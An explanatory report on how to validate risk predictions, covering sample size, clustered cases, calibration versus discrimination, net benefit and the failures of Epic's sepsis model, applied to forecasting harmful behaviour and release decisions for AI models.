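A large development sample does not reduce the sample size needed for external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) compared the effects of the two sample sizes using data from GUSTO, a large trial of treatments for heart attacks, with between 680 and 20,415 patients for development and the same range for validation. The uncertainty in most performance measures depended much more on the size of the validation sample than on the size of the development sample, but for measures of calibration the two mattered about equally.

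The usual rule of thumb for validation is at least 100 events and 100 non-events. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, cite a review in which just under half of the published studies had fewer than 100 events.

A small validation study can make a perfectly calibrated predictor look badly calibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a predictor of which patients in hospital with covid-19 would deteriorate. The predictor was perfectly calibrated in the simulation, but among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk went as high as 30%.

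Those studies had only about 43 events each. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found in *External validation of clinical prediction models* that even 100 or 200 events can leave calibration very uncertain. The number needed depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. If a predictor gives nearly everyone a risk between 18% and 22%, it is hard to tell whether the people at 22% really are at higher risk than those at 18%. Measuring discrimination also takes a lot of data. In one scenario with 200 events and 200 non-events, a typical confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.69 to 0.78, and halving its width took at least 700 events. For a real predictor of deep vein thrombosis, Snell and colleagues calculated that a validation study would need 2,430 people and 531 events.

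Validating a predictor takes more cases when the outcome is rare. *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) calculates the sample size needed to test a predictor of mechanical heart valve failure, which happens to 1.8% of patients. A precise test needs 9,835 patients, of whom 177 would have the event. The sample must be this large to estimate the calibration slope precisely, and Riley and colleagues expect that the slope will usually determine the sample size.

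They also give a simpler formula for the number of cases needed to check whether a predictor forecasts the right total number of events. To estimate the ratio of observed to expected events to within about 10%, researchers need 385 cases if the outcome occurs in half of them, and about 1,540 if it occurs in 20%. No one will test a predictor on 1,540 new and unrelated AI models soon, so for now researchers can properly validate only forecasts that use a smaller unit, such as a prompt or a combination of AI model and training dataset.

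### Related cases carry less information

Smaller units bring a different problem, because all the calculations so far assume independent cases, and two cases from the same AI model tend to have similar outcomes. The second case therefore adds less information than an independent one would. Shamsutdinova and her co-authors leave the extension to hierarchical data, where cases come in groups, to future work.

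Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which gives the effective sample size. Here m is the average number of cases in a group, or cluster, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. When ρ is 0, cases in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and when ρ is 1 they are all the same, so each cluster counts as only one case.

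The test set in Chen's study has 426 cases from five AI models, or about 85 each. If ρ were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 84.2 × 0.05, or about 5.2. The 426 cases would then give as much information as about 82 independent ones, and the effective number of events would fall from about 94 to 18. If ρ were 0.2, the effective sample size would be only 24.

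Adding more cases from the same five AI models would barely help. With ρ at 0.05, their effective sample size cannot exceed 5/0.05, or 100, however many cases are added. Spreading the same 426 cases over 50 AI models would raise it to about 310. The design effect describes the precision of an average, such as the share of cases with an event, so it is only a rough guide for discrimination and calibration. Cases also cluster by training dataset, and Chen and colleagues found that the dataset influenced the outcome more than the AI model or the type of behaviour did, so the true effective sample size may be even smaller.

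Prompts have the same weakness, because test writers often produce many of them from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the effective size of a test set is only 29% of its nominal size. Kaur also cites a test of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, the model went wrong in only about half of the sampled replies. The published count of prompts therefore does not measure how often a user would receive a harmful reply.

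*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error according to how similar the scores within each cluster are. This suits reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, or tests that repeat each question in many languages. But the correction becomes unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, gives about 50 clusters as the standard minimum. Chen's test set has five AI models, and even with 11 to 20 models as the clusters, a significance test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time.

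### No failures so far

Often a developer has no events to count because the AI model passed every test. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − r)^N, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after N trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

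For example, 1,000 test conversations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000. ChatGPT's rate of fabricated facts in Williams's data was about 268 per 100,000 replies. A model that failed at that rate would have about a 7% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per 100,000, the figure for extremist content, would take three million replies without a failure.

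Clustered prompts weaken the rule, as Kaur describes. If the 1,000 prompts came from 40 templates with 25 prompts each, and ρ were 0.1, they would be worth about 290 independent prompts, and the upper limit would rise from 0.3% to about 1%. Kaur regards using this smaller number in the rule as only a first approximation. The rule also holds only if the test prompts resemble what users will type, and running more trials cannot correct for a mismatch.

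When each AI model counts as one case, a few releases without a serious incident are weak evidence that the next will be safe. After four such releases, the chance of a serious incident at the next one could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. (This is the exact figure, since the approximation 3/N is too crude when N is so small.) Few people would expect the risk to be that high, but they would need reasons beyond the four releases to rule it out.

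### Working with few AI models

Researchers can get by with fewer cases in several ways, each with a price.

The simplest remedy for too little data is to use fewer inputs, which Riley and colleagues recommend over accepting more overfitting. In their blood-clot example, a team that could recruit only about 2,000 patients would have to cut its inputs from 25 to 12. The team should choose the 12 from earlier research, because choosing them by how well they fit the new data would reintroduce overfitting. Some of the discarded inputs may have been useful. In the example with AI models, a developer using one modestly predictive input would need only 90 cases to limit overfitting, but would still need 246 to estimate the overall risk.

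Penalized regression keeps all the inputs and pulls their effects towards zero, which makes the forecasts less extreme. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler found that this tends to raise the chance of an acceptable predictor. But researchers have to estimate the size of the penalty from the same small dataset. If the predictor fits that dataset very well by luck, they will usually estimate too small a penalty, so the method is least reliable when overfitting is worst. Riley and colleagues cite evidence that more flexible machine-learning methods can need more than ten times as many events per input as ordinary regression.

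Prior information can replace some of the missing data. A team with an existing predictor can keep the weights on its inputs and re-estimate only the average risk, and then it needs to meet only the third criterion. It can also multiply all the old weights by one new constant, which counts as a single input however many inputs the predictor has. This assumes that the inputs matter in the same proportions as before, which a new training method might change.

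A continuous outcome, such as a benchmark score of 71%, carries more information than a yes-or-no one, such as whether an AI model passed a threshold of 70%. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a predictor of children's fat-free body mass has 20 inputs that explain 90% of the variation, and data from only 68 children are needed to keep overfitting small. The 38 AI models in Pimpale's study therefore seem less inadequate, because that team forecast scores, often from a single input such as the release date.

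But the fat-free mass predictor needs 254 children, because researchers must also estimate how far individual results typically fall from the forecast. Estimating this spread requires 234 cases plus one for each input. An AI developer who expects a score of 60% needs the spread to work out the chance that the model will exceed a danger threshold of 70%. Validation also requires many cases. A predictor of back pain explained 40% of the variation among 53 people, with a confidence interval from 20% to 60%. Narrowing that interval to a width of ten percentage points would take 886 people.

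Finally, a team can get more events by training AI models to misbehave. The design effect suggests that money is usually better spent on a new base model than on another dataset for an old one. But deliberate training makes the average risk artificial. If researchers arrange for 22% of their cases to be events, a predictor built on those cases will predict roughly that rate everywhere, which is far too high for ordinary training runs where the behaviour appears in 1% of cases. The predictor may still rank cases well, but researchers have to re-estimate the average risk using cases from ordinary AI models, which are scarce.

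## Ranking risks correctly versus stating them correctly

Researchers measure discrimination (whether forecasts rank risks in the right order) separately from calibration (whether the stated percentages are accurate). Which matters more depends on how a developer wants to use the forecast.

### Measuring the order

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. To calculate it, researchers pair every event with every non-event and count the share of pairs in which the event got the higher forecast:

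AUROC = (1/(N₁N₀)) Σᵢ Σⱼ I(p̂ᵢ > p̂ⱼ)

Here N₁ is the number of events and N₀ the number of non-events, i runs over the events and j over the non-events, p̂ is the forecast probability, and I is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Fifty events and 950 non-events form 47,500 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.8 means that the predictor ranked 38,000 of them correctly.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this and many other measures with ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its AUROC was 0.91, which is very good.

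### Measuring the percentages

The simplest check on the percentages is the observed-to-expected ratio, O/E = Σy / Σp̂, where y is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, and p̂ is the predicted probability. ADNEX's forecasts added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 were observed. The ratio was therefore 1.23, which means the forecasts were too low overall. But a ratio of 1 does not prove that the forecasts are right, because overestimates for some cases can cancel out underestimates for others.

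Two further measures come from fitting a line to the outcomes:

logit P(Y=1) = a + b·logit(p̂)

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The calibration slope is b. To get the calibration intercept, researchers fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which should be 0. A positive intercept means the forecasts are too low on average, and a negative one means they are too high. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, so the true odds of cancer were roughly 2.2 times the forecast odds. Its slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1.

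A slope below 1, the usual mark of overfitting, means that the forecasts are too extreme. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, for example, the outcome occurs in 75% of cases with a forecast of 90% and in 25% of cases with a forecast of 10%. An AI developer should worry most about the low forecasts, because it is likely to release the AI models that receive them.

A predictor's forecasts can be both too high on average and too extreme. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a predictor of narrowed heart arteries that researchers built on data from 5,677 patients at European and American hospitals. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had a calibration intercept of −1.04, which indicates the first fault, and a calibration slope of 0.63, which indicates the second.

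A calibration curve gives more detail by plotting the observed frequency of the outcome against the forecast probability. Accurate forecasts lie along the diagonal. The curve can bend away from the diagonal even when the intercept is near 0 and the slope is near 1. It also averages over different kinds of cases. Among AI models with a forecast of 10%, the true risk could be 5% for one company's models and 15% for another's, and the curve could still lie on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian to expect accurate percentages for every combination of inputs.

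### One score for both

The Brier score reflects both the order and the percentages:

Brier = (1/N) Σ(p̂ − y)²

The size of a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome is. A forecaster who assigns every case the average risk, φ, will score φ(1 − φ) on average. That is 0.25 if the outcome occurs in half of cases, 0.0099 if it occurs in 1%, and about 0.001 if it occurs in 0.1%. A developer could therefore report a Brier score of 0.001 for a forecast of a rare disaster without any ability to predict it.

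The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the predictor with the constant forecast:

Skill = 1 − Brier/(φ(1 − φ))

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.133 and a skill of 0.47.

### Multiplying the odds by eight

Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated until a programming error multiplies the odds of every forecast by eight. The cases stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. But a forecast of 2% becomes 14%, because its odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.163. A developer that releases only AI models whose predicted risk is below 5% would now hold back a model it would otherwise have released. On the logit scale, the error adds ln 8, or 2.08, to every forecast, so the calibration slope stays at 1 while the intercept falls from 0 to −2.08.

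Understating risk is more dangerous than overstating it. If the forecast odds are eight times too low, an AI model with a 14% risk gets a forecast of 2%, and the same rule will release any model with a true risk below about 30%.

Researchers tested two predictors of heart disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overstated their risk, whereas QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, choosing NICE Framingham for its higher AUROC would mean selecting 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, rather than the 110 selected using QRISK2.

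EuroSCORE, a predictor of death after heart surgery, came to overstate risks but still ranked patients well. Two forecasters that Chen and colleagues tested had similar AUROCs (0.785 and 0.801) but quite different Brier scores (0.206 and 0.134). Conversely, a forecaster who gives every AI model the average risk gets the total number of events right but ranks the models no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

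Wrong percentages are usually easier to repair than a wrong order, because a predictor that ranks cases badly needs better inputs, which may not exist. Van Calster's group recalibrated ADNEX by fitting the line above and using it to correct every forecast. The O/E ratio went to 1.00 and the skill rose from 0.47 to 0.53, while the AUROC stayed at 0.911. They corrected and tested the forecasts on the same women, so the new figures are somewhat better than they would be on new patients.

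### False alarms when the outcome is rare

Suppose a predictor flags some AI models. Its sensitivity, the share of events it flags, is 0.60, and its specificity, the share of non-events it does not flag, is 0.96. If the outcome occurs in only one case per 1,000, nearly all of the flags will be false alarms.

If an outcome occurs in one case per 1,000, a predictor with 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity would catch 60 of the 100 events in 100,000 cases and raise 3,996 false alarms. Only about 1.5% of its alarms would be true. If the outcome occurred in 20% of cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 79% of the alarms true. At one case per 1,000, specificity would have to rise to about 99.94% for even half of the alarms to be true.

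The AUROC does not reflect any of this, because for a yes-or-no alarm it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.78 here whether the outcome is rare or common. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, is misleading for the same reason as in Chan's yes-or-no exercise. This predictor is right about 96% of the time, but someone who never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

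An alarm that is true 1.5% of the time can still be useful, because the flagged cases are about 15 times riskier than average. Having 67 false alarms for each true one may be acceptable if an alarm leads to another afternoon of testing, but it would be far too many if each alarm delayed a release by six months.

### Net benefit

AUROC and calibration aren't enough to decide whether a predictor is worth using. *Decision curve analysis* gives an example with two predictors of prostate cancer, one of which ranked patients better (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. To choose between them, a doctor has to weigh the harm of missing a cancer against the harm of a needless biopsy.

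Net benefit brings in those costs through a decision threshold, t, which is the lowest probability at which the decision-maker would act:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Here N is the number of cases, TP is the number of events that the predictor flags, and FP is the number of false alarms. The factor t/(1 − t) is the weight of a false alarm relative to a correctly flagged event. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a doctor who uses a threshold of 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy.

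For example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases are events, and that a predictor flags 100 cases and catches 30 of the events. With t at 0.1, the net benefit is

30/1,000 − (70/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.030 − 0.008 = 0.022

This is as good as catching 22 events per 1,000 cases with no false alarms. Without a predictor, the developer could flag every case or none. Flagging every case gives 50/1,000 − (950/1,000) × (0.1/0.9), or −0.056, because the 950 false alarms outweigh the 50 events caught. Flagging none gives 0, so the predictor is the best of the three options.

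*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a predictor beats flagging nothing exactly when the event rate among flagged cases is above t, and beats flagging everything exactly when the rate among unflagged cases is below t. In the example, the event rate is 30% among flagged cases and 2.2% (20 of 900) among unflagged ones, so the predictor beats both alternatives at the 10% threshold.

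A different threshold can change the answer. If the developer sets t at 2% and the predictor still flags the same 100 cases, flagging everything does slightly better than using the predictor (0.031 against 0.029), because the unflagged cases have a 2.2% risk, which is now above the threshold.

Miscalibration lowers net benefit even when the order is unaffected. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, calculated this for an outcome that occurs in 20% of cases and a predictor with an AUROC of 0.75, whose odds they shifted up or down:

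| Forecasts | Brier score | Net benefit at t = 5% | Net benefit at t = 10% | Net benefit at t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Too high (odds × 2.7) | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Too low (odds ÷ 2.7) | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Far too low (odds ÷ 7.4) | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| No predictor, flag everything | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.000 |

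At thresholds of 5% and 10%, using the predictors that understate the risk is worse than flagging everything. The Brier score is a poor guide to which predictor a developer should use, because it rates the forecasts that are too low better than those that are too high, even though the high forecasts are more useful when missing an event would be very harmful.

Beating both defaults does not prove that the percentages are good enough, either. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, by Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, describes a miscalibrated predictor that beat both but could have done substantially better after correction.

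### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that acting on a true danger brings a profit P, and acting on a false alarm causes a loss L. If the probability of danger is p, it makes sense to act when pP is greater than (1 − p)L. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out, this gives a threshold of

t = L/(L + P)

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a risk threshold for ovarian cancer in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They estimate that 95% of women die or become severely ill if doctors miss their cancer, compared with 15% if doctors catch it, so catching it lowers the risk by 80 percentage points. A needless operation causes serious complications in 5% of women. The threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

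Researchers often choose the threshold from the data instead, for example by minimising the total number of errors. This assumes that a missed cancer and a needless operation are equally bad. In the data that Wynants and colleagues used, this method gave a threshold of 31%, at which ADNEX missed 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at a threshold of 6%.

The threshold also depends on how much acting helps. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that has a 1% chance of causing a serious side effect, about as bad as the heart attack it is meant to prevent. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it. If it prevents one in five, the threshold falls to 5%. Similarly, a developer who delays a release without fixing the underlying problem accepts the drawbacks of delay for little benefit.

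### Catastrophic outcomes

For an AI release, L is the cost of a needless delay and P is the harm that a justified delay would prevent. For an ordinary harm such as bad financial advice, a company could roughly estimate both. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, P could be thousands or millions of deaths. If preventing the disaster is worth 100 needless delays, t is about 1%. If it is worth a million, t is about 0.0001%. People who disagree this much about P will disagree about whether to delay nearly every release.

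Doctors deal with uncertainty about the threshold t by agreeing on a range. For ADNEX, clinicians in several countries settled on 5% to 40%, and the predictor had a higher net benefit than both defaults across that range. It is much harder for a predictor to beat both defaults across a range of four orders of magnitude. If a predictor is best at some reasonable thresholds but not at others, Vickers and colleagues would regard it as unproven, or as useful only to people with particular preferences.

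A very low threshold also requires more evidence than anyone has. By Hoessly's rule, a predictor with t at 0.01% is better than holding back every AI model only if fewer than one in 10,000 of the AI models it clears cause the disaster. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 cleared AI models without a disaster.

Other dangerous industries set limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, the paper suggests a limit on how much a system may raise the probability of a given harm, such as a certain amount of damage from cybercrime.

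However, they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions. They recommend that companies use a limit on risk to help choose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. This is sensible because a developer can test for an ability but not for a one-in-a-million disaster. Calibration is still necessary, because somebody has to judge how much risk comes with a given level of ability. If that judgement is wrong by a factor of eight, the capability threshold will be in the wrong place.

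Koessler and colleagues also point out that a limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Setting a limit also requires value judgements about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on precautions, and what to do about uncertainty. They think regulators have the best claim to make these judgements, since the public bears much of the risk.

### When the order is enough

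A developer deciding what to test further needs only to know how the risks rank. If it has 400 combinations of training dataset and bad behaviour to consider and enough staff to examine 40, it should examine the 40 with the highest forecasts. Multiplying all the odds by eight would not change which 40 those are.

Even then, AUROC is an incomplete guide, because it covers the whole list and the staff will see only the top. They would also want to know how many of the 40 turned out to be real problems. Catching nearly every problem can also require a long list, even with a decent AUROC. Assel and colleagues calculate that a typical predictor with an AUROC of 0.75 has to flag about three-quarters of the non-events to catch 95% of events.

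The staff cannot tell from the ranking when to stop, because the 40 highest risks might all be below 0.01%, or the 360 that nobody examined might all be above 30%.

Forecasts must be calibrated when someone compares them with a fixed number. If a company promises to release an AI model only when the chance of a serious incident is below 1%, then serious incidents should occur in about 0.5% of the cases where the forecast is 0.5%. Calibration is also necessary when a regulator weighs a risk against a benefit, or when a company estimates how many harmful replies to expect among a billion. The O/E ratio may be enough for that estimate, because only the total matters. For a release rule, forecasts have to be accurate near the limit, and predicting 80% when the risk is 60% matters much less.

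A predictor with a modest AUROC can still be useful if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Wynants and colleagues give the example of couples with fertility problems, who can use a realistic estimate of their chance of pregnancy to plan, even though the predictor only moderately separates those who will conceive from those who will not.

### Which measures to report

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), by Van Calster's group, provides the most thorough current guidance. It assesses 32 measures using two tests. The first is whether a measure is proper, meaning that on average no set of wrong probabilities can score better than the true ones. The second is whether it measures only statistical performance or only the value of decisions. Seventeen measures passed both tests, 14 passed one, and the F1 score, which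 is popular in machine learning, failed both.

| Advice | Measures |
|---|---|
| Report | AUROC; calibration curve; net benefit over a range of thresholds; a plot of the forecasts for events and non-events |
| Optional | Brier score and skill; O/E ratio; calibration intercept and slope; sensitivity and specificity, if reported together |
| Avoid | Accuracy; balanced accuracy; F1; area under the precision-recall curve |

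Recalibrating ADNEX shows why a proper measure matters. The corrected forecasts were closer to the truth, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.76. The correction raised the forecasts, which put more women with benign tumours above the threshold. Accuracy counts each of these false positives the same as a missed cancer. Net benefit hardly changed (0.443 before and 0.444 after).

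Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit needs a confidence interval. Vickers and colleagues mostly think it doesn't, arguing that a person hurrying home should take the bus route with the shorter average time even if the difference is not statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. Hoessly's advice seems better for AI models, because studies have few independent cases and a developer, unlike the person choosing a bus, can often wait and collect more evidence. Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can help when a decision can be postponed in this way.

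Many machine-learning researchers consider AUROC misleading for rare outcomes and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which is built from sensitivity and the share of alarms that are true. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC correctly measures ranking however rare the outcome is, and was never meant to reflect how serious errors are. They object that the precision-recall area ignores true negatives, the cases that a predictor rightly leaves alone. These cases clearly matter, since in medicine they are patients who avoid a needless operation, and in AI they are models that a developer rightly releases on time.

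The advice may not carry over to forecasts about single prompts. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about settings where true negatives are not well defined, such as searching a scan for tumours. Prompts can have the same problem, since a tester can add a million harmless recipe requests to a test set. The predictor will rank nearly all of them below the dangerous prompts, so its AUROC will rise even though it is no better at telling a dangerous chemistry question from an innocent one.

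## Clinical models that failed when tested elsewhere

In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in a large share of American hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but researchers who tested the model on their own patients mostly got much lower figures.

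### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed its model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Version 1 of the model gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen.

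*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested version 1 of the predictor on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the predictor would have flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A warning would have been most useful for the patients whom doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time, but the predictor identified only 183 of them.

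*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the external tests of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65 over 922,754 encounters. That total overstates the evidence, because nine of the 11 patient groups came from one hospital network and the other two came from the University of Michigan over overlapping periods, so the review probably counted many Michigan stays twice. Still, the AUROC in the 11 groups ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even the best result was below Epic's range.

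The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of the nine networked hospitals, in which version 1 of the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to recognise in patients who are already very ill.

### Doctors' suspicions in the data

Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but was not wrong. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Version 1 therefore learned to predict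 when doctors would recognise sepsis. A patient whose sepsis doctors missed entirely could count as not having it.

The inputs also included antibiotics, which was a related fault. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a predictor that raises its score after the order will look accurate without giving the doctor new information. Statisticians call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the outcome that would not be available when a forecast could still help.

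Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from such information. They calculated version 1's performance on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. The last calculation used only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test for suspected sepsis). They also built a simple baseline from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders.

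| Scores included | Version 1 AUROC | Baseline AUROC | Sepsis cases caught by version 1 | True alarms from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | not reported | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 | 20% | 5% |

When version 1 raised a sepsis alarm before doctors had acted, the alarm was correct 5% of the time. Picking patients at random would have been correct about as often, because 4.9% of them had sepsis.

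Leakage probably does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Forecasting is harder early in a stay, when there are fewer test results. The baseline also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, although it used no information about treatment. But version 1 fell further and ended below this simple baseline, which a commercial product ought to beat.

Even a predictor with poor discrimination may help patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whose staff could see Epic's warnings got antibiotics faster than patients who received usual care, and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital. Perhaps a warning prompts doctors to act sooner on a suspicion they already have. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which version 1 did not speed up antibiotics.

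### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis predictor in 2022. It replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function, and let hospitals tune the predictor on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. To compare the health systems, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

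| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | True alarms, per encounter | True alarms, per prediction over four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 2% |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so it did worse at some sites than at others. Version 2's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only the scores it gave before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. By that measure, Epic had largely fixed version 1's worst fault.

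But the same score meant different things in different places. If doctors in Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, they would have caught fewer than 60% of their sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. False alarms also remained a serious problem, since staff would have to respond to 24 to 69 alerts over a four-hour window to find one case.

The 60% figure is also too high. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, version 2 caught only about 42% of cases there at the threshold of 14.

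Staff could see the alerts, which also makes the results harder to interpret. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the researchers used these orders to identify suspected infections. The predictor could therefore help create the outcome it forecasts. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when hospitals switched versions. This is some reassurance, but version 1 also sent alerts and could have had the same effect.

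Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. They compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC varied with the definition, from 0.94 under the one American hospitals use for quality reporting to 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. The model may still depend partly on doctors' decisions, because its AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first lactate order.

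Results depend even more on what counts as one case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine. The AUROC was 0.86 when each stay counted as one case but 0.62 when each prediction did, and the share of alarms that were true fell from 14.5% to 4%.

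The first method makes the model look better than it is because it relies on the time of sepsis onset, which a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert does not know. For patients with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which left out earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were usually much shorter and so had fewer chances of a false alarm.

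Even a correct prediction that a patient will meet the Sepsis-3 definition may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the definition. In Wong's study, the typical correct alert at Emory came 1.9 hours before the patient met it.

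Hospitals have been slow to replace the older predictor. According to Epic, 95 organisations used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 still used version 1.

### Hip fractures, heart disease and covid-19

A predictor can also succeed by using features that have little to do with the disease. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays, which got an AUROC of 0.78 on other X-rays from the same source. Networks of the same kind could also identify the scanner model from the image almost perfectly, and could often detect whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as urgent. These details help predict fractures because hospitals do not send patients to scanners at random. A predictor that used only these facts about the hospital's procedures, without the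 image, reached an AUROC of 0.89.

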